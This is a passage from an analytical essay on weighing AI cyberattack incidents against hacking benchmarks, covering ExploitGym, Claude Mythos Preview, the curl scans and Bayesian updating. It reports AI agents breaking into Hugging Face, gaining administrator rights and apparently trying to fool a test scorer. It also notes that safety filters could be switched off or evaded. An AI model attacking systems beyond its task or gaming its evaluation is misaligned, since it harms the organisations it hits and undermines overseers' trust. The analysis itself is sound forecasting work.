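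The token budget can also change the estimated speed of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If task length doubles every five months at the smaller budget, it doubles about every three months at the larger one. Over two years, the slower trend multiplies task length by 28 and the faster one by about 200. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller budget would find later incidents surprising even if progress had been steady.

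The right correction differs between benchmarks, however. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already allowed about 16 million tokens, added only 0.3 points. On a medical test, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget.

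McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit many answers and gave credit if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the models learned after each answer whether it was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Many kinds of work don't offer such feedback, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. This is less of a problem for hacking tests, since a real attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

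### Refusals, impossible tasks and early versions

Safety filters can make a model seem less capable than it is. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on their benchmark, which OpenAI was using when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The model built 120 working attacks with OpenAI's safety filters off, but none with the filters on and the ordinary prompt. In 88% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

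Models may also give up too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues read the records and found that the newer model often stopped early after deciding that nobody could exploit the flaw. It may sometimes have been right. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60–70% of the tasks are possible even with standard defences switched off. abstatisticalconsulting, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, adds that the share is probably much lower with the defences on. The best result, 157 tasks by Claude Mythos Preview, is 17% of all 898 tasks, but about 27% of the possible ones if 65% are possible.

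A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to separate them. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores shows how quickly this happens. Its slope is

s × p × (1 − p)

where p is the expected score and s the steepness of the curve. The slope is 0.25s at a score of 50% but only about 0.05s at 95%. An improvement in ability that would lift a score from 50% to 73% lifts a score of 95% only to 98%, and a few faulty questions are enough to hide a difference that small.

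Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks is one example. It has only six tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the institute keeps this low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

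A score may also come from a version of a model that the company has since improved. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems. A newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so a search for that name could turn up either result.

### What hacking tests leave out

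Tests can overstate ability by doing part of the attacker's work. ExploitGym gives the agent the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the agent doesn't have to find either. The main test also switches off standard defences, such as loading programs at random places in memory, which makes their location harder for an attacker to predict. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences back on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120.

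GPT-5.4 began one attack with five lines of code that crashed only a test build of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' scripts. It worked out how to read the program's memory and eventually took control of the program. But the attack relied on defences being turned off, and the model could not repeat it once they were on.

AISI's early ranges made the attacker's work easier by having no defenders and giving the agent network access from the start. The newer Zero Energy range has stronger security controls and is more demanding.

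When a test leaves out several obstacles that a real attacker would face, the chances of getting past each one multiply. Suppose a model can exploit 60% of the flaws it is given. Against a real company, suppose it has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw, a 30% chance of getting past the standard defences and a 50% chance of finishing before anyone stops it. Its chance of breaking in is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5%. An attacker who wants one particular company's data will probably fail. But an attacker willing to try 50 similar companies has a 90% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. The benchmark's 60% is therefore a much better guide to whether there will be an incident somewhere than to the danger for any one company.

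### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was a large advance both in finding software flaws and in building attacks that use them. Good tests existed for building attacks but not for finding flaws, and much of the argument that followed arose because people treated the two skills as one.

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, as measured by the Cyber-ECI, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend, but the size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

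Epoch AI found two reasons why sceptics had seen no lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. Some of the results they used came from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't have shown a large lead. On The Last Ones, the early version and GPT-5.5 each succeeded three times in ten, while the April version succeeded six times. The April version was also the only model to complete Cooling Tower. It succeeded three times and GPT-5.5 never did, in 20 attempts between them. If the April version were no better than GPT-5.5 there, it would still have had about a 10% chance of getting all three successes. Neither range is convincing alone, but both favour Mythos Preview, as do the newer benchmarks.

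Even on a single unsaturated benchmark, the comparison depends on what counts as success. Wang and colleagues recorded whether each model captured the flag by any route, whether it used the flaw it was told to use, and whether its attack still worked with standard defences on.

| Result on ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag captured by any route | 226 | 210 | 1.1 |
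| Flag captured through the prescribed flaw | 157 | 120 | 1.3 |
| The same, with standard defences on | 45 | 21 | 2.1 |

A sceptic could accurately cite the top row, and Anthropic the bottom one. The bottom row is the most relevant to attacks on up-to-date software, and there Mythos Preview did about twice as well as GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 solved more of the tasks involving the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, with or without the defences. Both totals probably understate what the models can do, because each model had only one two-hour attempt per task. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks near the end.

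There was no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so people turned to real-world events. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations had disclosed, and found 142% more in April and 262% more in May than the 2025 average. The rise could reflect a much better model, more searching, or both, because Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws. If the partners spent three times as many hours searching, finding 20% more per hour would be enough to produce May's count, which was 3.6 times the 2025 average. Nobody has published the figures needed to separate the two effects.

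The Firefox browser is a slightly better case because its developers had used an older model in a similar way. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that they fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they were using new software to direct Claude Opus 4.6 at the code. In April they fixed 423, and Mythos Preview had found more than 200 of them. Wiblin's conclusion that both the software and the model made a large difference is plausible, though he does not know how much computing went into each month's search.

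The sceptics' best evidence came from a scan of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the episode in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him a report in May listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better.

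Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Later events make that hard to believe. By late May, Stenberg's team had confirmed 12 vulnerabilities for its next release, a record. The release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). In October the team was preparing fixes for another 22, and Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) rates one of them high severity, the first since 2023. By November the total for the year was 81.

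The single finding was therefore only a small part of what was there to find. It came from one scan by a third party, and a longer or better-directed search with the same model might have found more. But the later discoveries don't show that Mythos Preview was exceptional. An AI tool from the start-up Aisle found six of that year's vulnerabilities. When an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, the team confirmed only five, all of low severity. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* notes that the team had by then become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

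A forecaster can include doubt about elicitation in the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one scan of curl would find four confirmed vulnerabilities on average if Mythos Preview was a big leap at finding flaws, and one if it wasn't. By the Poisson distribution, the chance of finding exactly one is 7% with a leap and 37% without, a ratio of 5 to 1 against the leap. Now suppose there is an even chance that the scan was too shallow to show any difference, and would find one on average either way. The chance of finding exactly one with a leap is then the average of 7% and 37%, or 22%, and the ratio falls to 1.7 to 1.

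The evidence supports a large advance in building attacks but doesn't settle how large the advance in finding flaws was. Epoch AI reached much the same view, adding that Mythos Preview gave fewer false alarms and was better at judging how serious a flaw was. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities. He withdrew his claim that it could "break into almost any computer on Earth", partly because a model that finds serious flaws may still be unable to combine enough of them to get in.

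### When an incident should outweigh the benchmarks

An incident deserves the most weight when tests of the same skill are saturated, absent or poor at eliciting what the model can do, because forecasters are then more uncertain about that skill before the incident. If several unsaturated benchmarks already measure the skill, forecasters have less to learn from the incident and should give it the least weight.

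If the forecaster's uncertainty and the incident's margin of error both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the weight that the incident should get is

weight of the incident = B² / (B² + I²)

where B is the standard deviation of the estimate from the benchmarks and I is the standard deviation of the estimate from the incident. The new estimate is the average of the two, using that weight.

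Benchmarks put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with an interval of 3 to 13 months and a standard deviation of about three months. Suppose an incident then suggests that the model is 12 months ahead, but with a standard deviation of six months, because nobody knows how much help the model had. The incident gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 36), or 20%, and the estimate rises from seven months to eight.

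Without useful benchmarks, the forecaster might start by assuming that the model is on trend, with a standard deviation of 12 months. The same incident now gets a weight of 144 / (144 + 36), or 80%, and the estimate rises from zero to almost ten months.

How much weight an incident deserves changes as new tests appear and old ones become too easy. In April 2026, a confirmed case of an agent finding a serious unknown flaw would have been valuable evidence, since no good public benchmark covered that skill. Later that year, such a case could be compared with results from FrontierCyber, which sets models challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the benchmark's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 140 challenges still unsolved, the benchmark can measure much further progress, so a similar incident today should change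 a forecast less.

A saturated test still sets a minimum for what the best models can do, even if it shows little about their upper limit. If every leading model can complete a hacking task that takes an expert eight hours, an incident that needed two hours of expert work reveals nothing new about the best models. An incident that would have taken an expert a month could reveal something new, because it is far beyond anything in the test.

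Several benchmarks can also leave out the same thing. Most hacking tests have no one watching the network, so even when their results agree, they don't show how well models do against defenders who respond. Even one incident is useful for answering that question. The attack on Hugging Face added little to what Epoch AI already expected of the models' hacking skills, but it showed how agents fared inside a working company, whose staff eventually detected them and shut them out.

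Incidents during tests need another adjustment, because models may be able to do more in tests than in ordinary use. The models that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review of OpenAI's public products. In ExploitGym, safety filters cut GPT-5.5's successes from 120 to none. That comparison used only the ordinary prompt, though, and an attacker who disguised the request might have got further.

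The ceiling also becomes easier to reach with time, because downloadable models keep improving and people who run them on their own computers can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to run a model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, by around the start of 2027.

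## What little harm and long quiet periods show

Drawing conclusions from harm that did not happen can be sound, but it usually justifies a smaller update than people expect. For example, some people thought the attack on Hugging Face was partly good news because it did so little damage. A few weeks earlier, others had taken comfort from the calm that followed the release of GPT-5.5.

### Cowen's three updates and Alexander's reply

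In *The optimal Bayesian update?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen listed three ways to update on the attack. One could worry more because it came sooner and was more dramatic than expected. One could worry less because "the inferior Chinese cyber-defense seems to have performed just fine", or because the attack had, as far as anyone could tell, harmed nobody. Cowen called the net effect indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the two reasons to worry less.

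If news of serious harm would raise a forecaster's probability of disaster, news of no serious harm must lower it. This is because their probability before the news must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose someone has heard that AI agents attacked a company, but not what damage they did. They give a 30% chance that such agents will cause a disaster within five years, and a 5% chance that this attack did serious harm. If news of serious harm would raise their 30% to 60%, news of no serious harm must lower it to about 28.4%, because 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 28.4 is about 30. The fall is small because they already expected no serious harm.

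Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the first mild instance of a danger is very weak evidence about later ones. He imagines a patient with early-stage cancer who is reassured because the first symptom is only a slight cough. His other examples are the light rain at the edge of a hurricane and a first bomb at Pearl Harbor that happens to kill nobody.

A cancer or a hurricane gets worse, so a mild start is normal even when the danger is great. A bomb that misses is different, because it is already as powerful as the ones that follow. Suppose one attack in 50 by AI agents does $1 billion of damage and the other 49 do $1 million each. The average is then about $21 million, but there is a 98% chance that the first attack does only $1 million. If every attack did $1 million, that chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.98, so a first attack that does $1 million is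 hardly any evidence against the view that some attacks will do far more.

However, the cancer example assumes part of what Cowen doubts. Doctors know how cancer progresses because they have seen millions of patients, but nobody has a comparable record of AI agents attacking on their own initiative. Alexander answers that we already know how harmful hacking can be, and that AI keeps improving. This is a good reason to expect more capable attacks, but defences may improve as fast.

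### How well the defence performed

Cowen's second update relies on a misunderstanding that was common in July. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to detect the attack and understand its scope. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion was first flagged by an automated system that uses an unnamed language model to sort security alerts. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2 to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, because the safety filters of commercial models had blocked the request. With AI, this analysis took hours instead of days, which helps a company recover from a break-in but does not prevent one.

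Hugging Face's other defences were slow to respond. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) summarises the company's later technical report, in which Hugging Face admits that several security tools raised alerts but nobody connected them during the attack. The agents gained administrator rights across several internal clusters. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but by the end of 12 July the agents had carried out about 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions that the company later recovered.

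Alexander exaggerates in the other direction when he writes that the attackers got everything they wanted. They found little that helped them fool the scorer. According to Greenblatt and his fellow investigators, the attack had slowed considerably by the morning of 12 July, partly because the agents had found so little and partly because many of their runs had ended. The defenders therefore deserve only part of the credit for stopping the attack.

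The claim that nobody was harmed has better support. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

The damage was small mainly because of what the agents were trying to do. They had also obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, which a criminal could have used to send malicious software to its users. The lack of damage is mildly reassuring about these agents' inclinations, but it is almost no evidence about what an attacker with the same access and worse aims could do.

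### Why people take too much comfort from near misses

In their 2008 paper *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reported experiments on how people react when luck saves them from harm. In one, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft to save time. One group read that the mission went smoothly, another that a flaw nearly ruined it but the sun happened to be in a position that saved it, and a third that the same flaw destroyed it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth flight, and lower after the failure.

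In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe storm was likely. They all knew that a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three-quarters of those who had heard that the rover came through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who had heard nothing about earlier storms.

Earlier escapes can justify lowering an estimate. A rover with a 40% chance of failure per storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time, so three escapes would be some evidence that 40% was too high. But the participants who chose to drive still accepted the 40% figure and had just become more comfortable with the risk.

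Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The nuclear industry interpreted a harmless precursor to the Three Mile Island accident in the first way. To avoid the same mistake with an AI incident, a forecaster can ask which part of the outcome was luck and how the incident would have ended without it.

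### Cowen's request for numbers

In August Cowen published *Act like it is science*, which challenged people who were worried about the attack to make testable predictions. He asked them for a numerical forecast of how much AI break-ins would add to the cost of cybersecurity, and a method for measuring the added cost two or three years later. He also asked which stocks or other assets they had bet against. Cowen expected some extra costs, but not enough to stop stocks from making money on average.

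Asking forecasters for a method and a number is reasonable because a written number is hard to reinterpret later. Checking whether they bet against stocks is a much worse test. Suppose an investor gives a 5% chance that AI attacks will halve share prices next year, and otherwise expects an 8% gain. Their expected return is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 50, or about 5%, so they should not bet against the market, even though they have good reason to worry about a crash.

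Cost forecasts also need careful scoring. If a disastrous attack has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is an 86% chance that three years will pass without one. Someone who had accurately warned of the danger would then look like an alarmist. A better method is to ask forecasters for the probability that costs will exceed each of several amounts, and to score many such forecasts together.

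### What zero events can rule out

Statisticians use a simple rule to put a limit on the rate of something that has not happened yet. If each of n independent opportunities has a probability p of producing an event, the chance of no events at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

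p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 opportunities without an event, the upper bound on the event's rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, since the rule of three only excludes rates that would probably have produced an event by now. The rule also applies to periods of time, so a year without an event puts the upper bound at about three events a year.

Quiet periods lower a forecast slowly. For the less certain of the two forecasters who expected 0.05 serious break-ins a year, one break-in nearly tripled the expected rate, but a quiet year would lower it only to 0.5 / 11, or about 0.045.

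The rule assumes a constant rate, which is a poor fit when models are getting better at hacking. Suppose the expected number of serious attacks doubles every four months, so that each year brings eight times as many as the last. After a year with no serious attacks, the upper limit on the expected number is still three for that year, but it is 24 for the next.

Restricted access reduces the number of attempts that test a model's capabilities. If 10,000 people ask a model to break into a company and none succeeds, the upper bound on its success rate appears to be 0.03%. But if a safety filter blocked 99% of those requests, only 100 attempts tested the model itself, and the bound for the unfiltered model is 3%. The attempts also aren't fully independent, because a trick that gets one person past the filter may work for everyone.

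Events that nobody notices also weaken the rule. If only a fraction q of events becomes known, the bound rises to

p ≈ 3 / (nq)

which is ten times higher if people learn of one event in ten.

### GPT-5.5's quiet release

These problems all affect the sceptics' argument from the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release. GPT-5.5 was generally available by 30 April (Willison, 2026), and Epoch AI was discussing the argument by 11 June. By the rule above, six weeks without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about 26 catastrophes a year.

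The table compares several predicted rates with the view that there would be no catastrophes. The last column is for someone who began with a 50% probability on each view.

| Predicted rate | Expected number in six weeks | Chance of none | Probability of this view after six quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 6 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One a month | 1.4 | 25% | 20% |
| One a year | 0.12 | 89% | 47% |
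| One a decade | 0.01 | 99% | 49.7% |

The quiet weeks were therefore strong evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but they barely counted against predictions of a catastrophe within a year or so. Six weeks was also too short to test the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's warning in June that AI would transform hacking and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

OpenAI's safety filters kept most attackers from using GPT-5.5's full ability. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a more permissive version only to vetted defenders. Mythos Preview was also restricted, and its early users were looking for flaws to fix. These precautions may partly explain the calm, in which case the calm is not a reason to remove them.

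The quiet period also had more incidents than people knew about at the time. Gemini's break-ins and the attack on RubyGems both happened in May but became public only in September. Neither was a catastrophe, so the sceptics' literal claim is still true, but they were wrong if they thought that leading models were not attacking anyone.

One explanation for the quiet weeks does favour the sceptics, which is that models may do much worse against defenders who respond. If so, one would expect few disasters even without filters. GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the network had no active defences. However, the quiet weeks fit the other explanations just as well.

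### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. AI was helping software companies find far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

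Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which gives advice on "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks. The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned attacks on newly found flaws and the later one covered AI-assisted attacks in general. But the rise had already been under way for two months when the earlier statement was made, so it would have been wrong to read that statement as a sign that all was quiet.

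In the United States, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these frameworks, Artex. Japan has the most detailed numbers. Its privacy regulator counted 830 reported breaches by unauthorised access in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

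From April to August, Japanese companies had reported 961 such breaches, or about six a day. Someone who extended that rate would have expected about 100 in the first 16 days of October, an eighth of the actual number. The estimate would have failed despite being based on hundreds of events, because the rate changed.

The Japanese figures are weaker evidence about AI than about breaches. Xinhua's article does not mention AI, and *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools but does not give a share. The breach reports also may not be independent. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) points to the role of outside suppliers, and one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its clients to file reports. The news may also have prompted some companies to look for and find older breaches.

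Still, the British and American warnings are about AI specifically, and together with the Japanese figures they make it very unlikely that the spring was quiet because the rate of incidents was low and stable. They are much weaker evidence of what AI can do. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

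The NCSC attributes the rise largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Given how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, one equivalent to GPT-5.5 would be expected only around November. But the rise began in September, which suggests that attackers either used weaker models or bought access to stronger ones. Either way, they needed time to adopt the tools, so a forecaster who checked for harm six weeks after GPT-5.5's release checked too early.

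The autumn attacks don't settle the argument between Cowen and Alexander, because people chose the targets and directed the AI. Alexander expected worse to follow from agents that attack on their own initiative, and a wave of human-directed crime is hardly evidence for that. Cowen expected extra costs that society could bear. These attacks have been costly, but nobody has yet shown that society can't bear them. They are relevant to his request for a cost forecast, which would have to cover damage by people using AI as well as by AI acting alone.

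In December the NCSC published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the most advanced models. Its statement a week earlier that attackers' tools offered nothing new was about cheap tools criminals already had, so the two are consistent. If criminals continue to lag months behind the most advanced models, the attacks of one season will be a poor guide to what attackers can do in the next.

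## Working out the size of the update

An incident that a forecaster already expected can change their forecast only by a limited amount. Three short calculations show how small that limit is and how to update when the incident was less expected. The probabilities are illustrative.

### Events that a forecaster expected

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to claim H, that AI agents can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. They also give an 80% chance to event E, that the press will report such an attack within a year. Their 50% is again a weighted average of what they might believe afterwards:

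P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The last product can't be negative, so

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

and the ceiling is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. If the forecaster jumps to 90% when the report appears, either they didn't really expect it or they are overreacting.

Seeing evidence E can raise the probability of a hypothesis H to at most P(H)/P(E), and it reaches that ceiling only if H makes E certain. If a forecaster gives H a 50% chance, and thinks an incident report within a year is 90% likely if H is true and 70% likely if H is false, a report should raise H only to 56%. A year without a report should lower H to 25%. This change is larger because the forecaster thought a report was 80% likely overall.

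The Forecasting Research Institute built this limit into a survey described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). It asked people for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the chance of some earlier event, and the chance of extinction if that event happened. If the second number times the third exceeded the first, the institute asked them to revise their answers.

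One superforecaster, a respondent with an excellent forecasting record, gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be stopping large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. If that happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. These answers are coherent, because the first two probabilities limit the updated estimate to at most 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. An update to 10% implies that half of the extinction risk this person saw lay in the 0.5% of futures where AI had first disrupted people's lives in this way.

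The averages for the group of eight superforecasters do exceed the limit. They gave the event a 16% chance on average, which allows at most a sixfold increase in the estimated chance of extinction, but their average increase was 13-fold. Almost all of that came from the one person with the hundredfold answer. The limit applies to each forecaster's own numbers, and a group's averages can exceed it even when every member is consistent.

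### An incident as a minimum

Some incidents establish a minimum level of ability. Call that level L, and let M be a higher level that the forecaster cares about. Any system that has reached M has also reached L, so

P(at least M | at least L) = P(at least M) / P(at least L)

This is the ceiling from the first calculation, and here belief reaches it exactly.

Let L be the ability to break into a real company at least occasionally, and M the ability to break into a well-defended one more often than not. Suppose two forecasters learn that AI agents have broken into a real company.

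| Forecaster | Chance of L before | Chance of M before | Chance of M after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hacking tests | 95% | 30% | 32% |
| Did not follow them | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The second forecaster moves much further, mostly to catch up with what the tests had already shown.

The calculation assumes that the incident was equally likely at every level above L. If systems at M or above were twice as likely to cause it as those between L and M, the first forecaster should go to 48% instead of 32%. It is hard to know whether they would be, because a more capable agent can get into more places but may also have less reason to cheat on a test and may be better at hiding a break-in.

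### An incident as a rough measurement

An incident can also suggest roughly how capable models are. Suppose investigators judge that an attack would have taken human experts six times as long as the longest hacking task the trend implied models could complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Six times as long is 2.6 doublings, so the incident suggests that models are about 12 months ahead of trend. If the estimate of the experts' time could easily be wrong by a factor of almost four, the standard error is about nine months.

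Suppose two forecasters think that models are exactly on trend, and weigh the incident with the formula used for Mythos Preview's lead. The first has benchmarks that narrow the uncertainty to 3 months, so the incident gets a weight of 3² / (3² + 9²), or 10%, and moves the estimate by 1.2 months. The second has no useful benchmarks and an uncertainty of 12 months, so the incident gets a weight of 12² / (12² + 9²), or 64%, and moves the estimate by 7.7 months.

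The first forecaster's uncertainty falls only from 3 months to 2.8, while the second's falls from 12 to 7.2. So after an incident, looking up the benchmarks would usually improve a forecast more than studying the incident would.

A lead over the trend also depends on which trend the forecaster used. Epoch AI measured Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in hacking against a straight line that began in early 2025. But *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the same generation of models as following a longstanding trendline, with no jump. A forecaster who had drawn a steeper line would see a smaller lead in the same attack.

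### Why one event says little about the rate of growth

Models could be 12 months ahead of trend because of a single jump or because progress has been faster for some time. One observation can't distinguish these explanations, and most of the update should go to whichever was more uncertain beforehand.

The second forecaster's uncertainty about today's position is 12 months. If they think progress may have changed speed six months ago, with a standard deviation of 50% around the old speed, this contributes only 3 months of uncertainty (0.5 × 6). The variance from the change in speed is therefore 9 (3²) out of a total of 144 (12²), and the rest comes from possible jumps. When the incident moves the estimated position by 7.7 months, only a sixteenth of that movement, about half a month, is attributed to faster progress. Gaining half a month over six months is a speed-up of 8%.

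Record-breaking benchmark results have had a similarly small effect. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months, which raises the growth in task length over a year from 7.2 times to 8 times. AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an "isolated break" in its own hacking trend or the start of a faster one. With any one of the earlier models left out, that trend's doubling time had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But growth estimates can still change. As recently as November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months.

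Treating a one-time jump in capabilities as a new growth rate causes the biggest errors in forecasts of the most distant dates. If models are a year ahead of the forecast but progress continues at the old speed, a milestone expected in ten years is now nine years away. If progress has doubled in speed, the milestone is five years away.

A second observation from another date helps far more in estimating growth than more detail about the first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updated a model that simulates many possible futures. The group first kept only the simulations in which AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, a figure it derived from an estimate by METR. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the model's forecasts moved later. Together, the two figures implied slower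 growth than was typical in the simulations selected to match only the November figure.

### Counting the same model twice

A model's benchmark scores and an incident that the same model caused both depend on how good that model is, so it is usually a mistake to multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were separate pieces of evidence about AI in general.

Let H be the claim that leading models in general are far ahead of trend. If H is true, any particular model has an 80% chance of being far ahead, and if H is false, it has a 20% chance. A model that is far ahead has a 95% chance of getting a very high score and a 30% chance of causing an incident. For other models, these chances are 5% and 3%.

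| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for H | Forecast for someone who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| High score alone | 3.3 | 46% |
| Incident alone | 2.9 | 42% |
| Both, wrongly multiplied | 9.8 | 71% |
| Both, calculated together | 3.9 | 50% |

Even if the forecaster were certain that this model is far ahead, the ratio would be only 4 (0.8 / 0.2). The high score already brings the ratio close to 4, so the incident multiplies it by only 1.2. To learn more about H, the forecaster needs evidence about other models.

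The overlap was unusually large in the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking one of the tests used in Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Someone who had already raised their forecast because of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores should have raised it only a little more in July, to allow for the research model that the public tests hadn't covered.

Forecasting methods can overlap too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland and his colleagues used three methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks models can do. All three gave similar dates, which made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but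 the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs and ran all three through one model. They acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Forecasts written in advance

After an incident, forecasters can easily choose likelihoods that justify what they already feel. Writing a conditional forecast before the event prevents this by recording what they would believe if the event happened and if it didn't.

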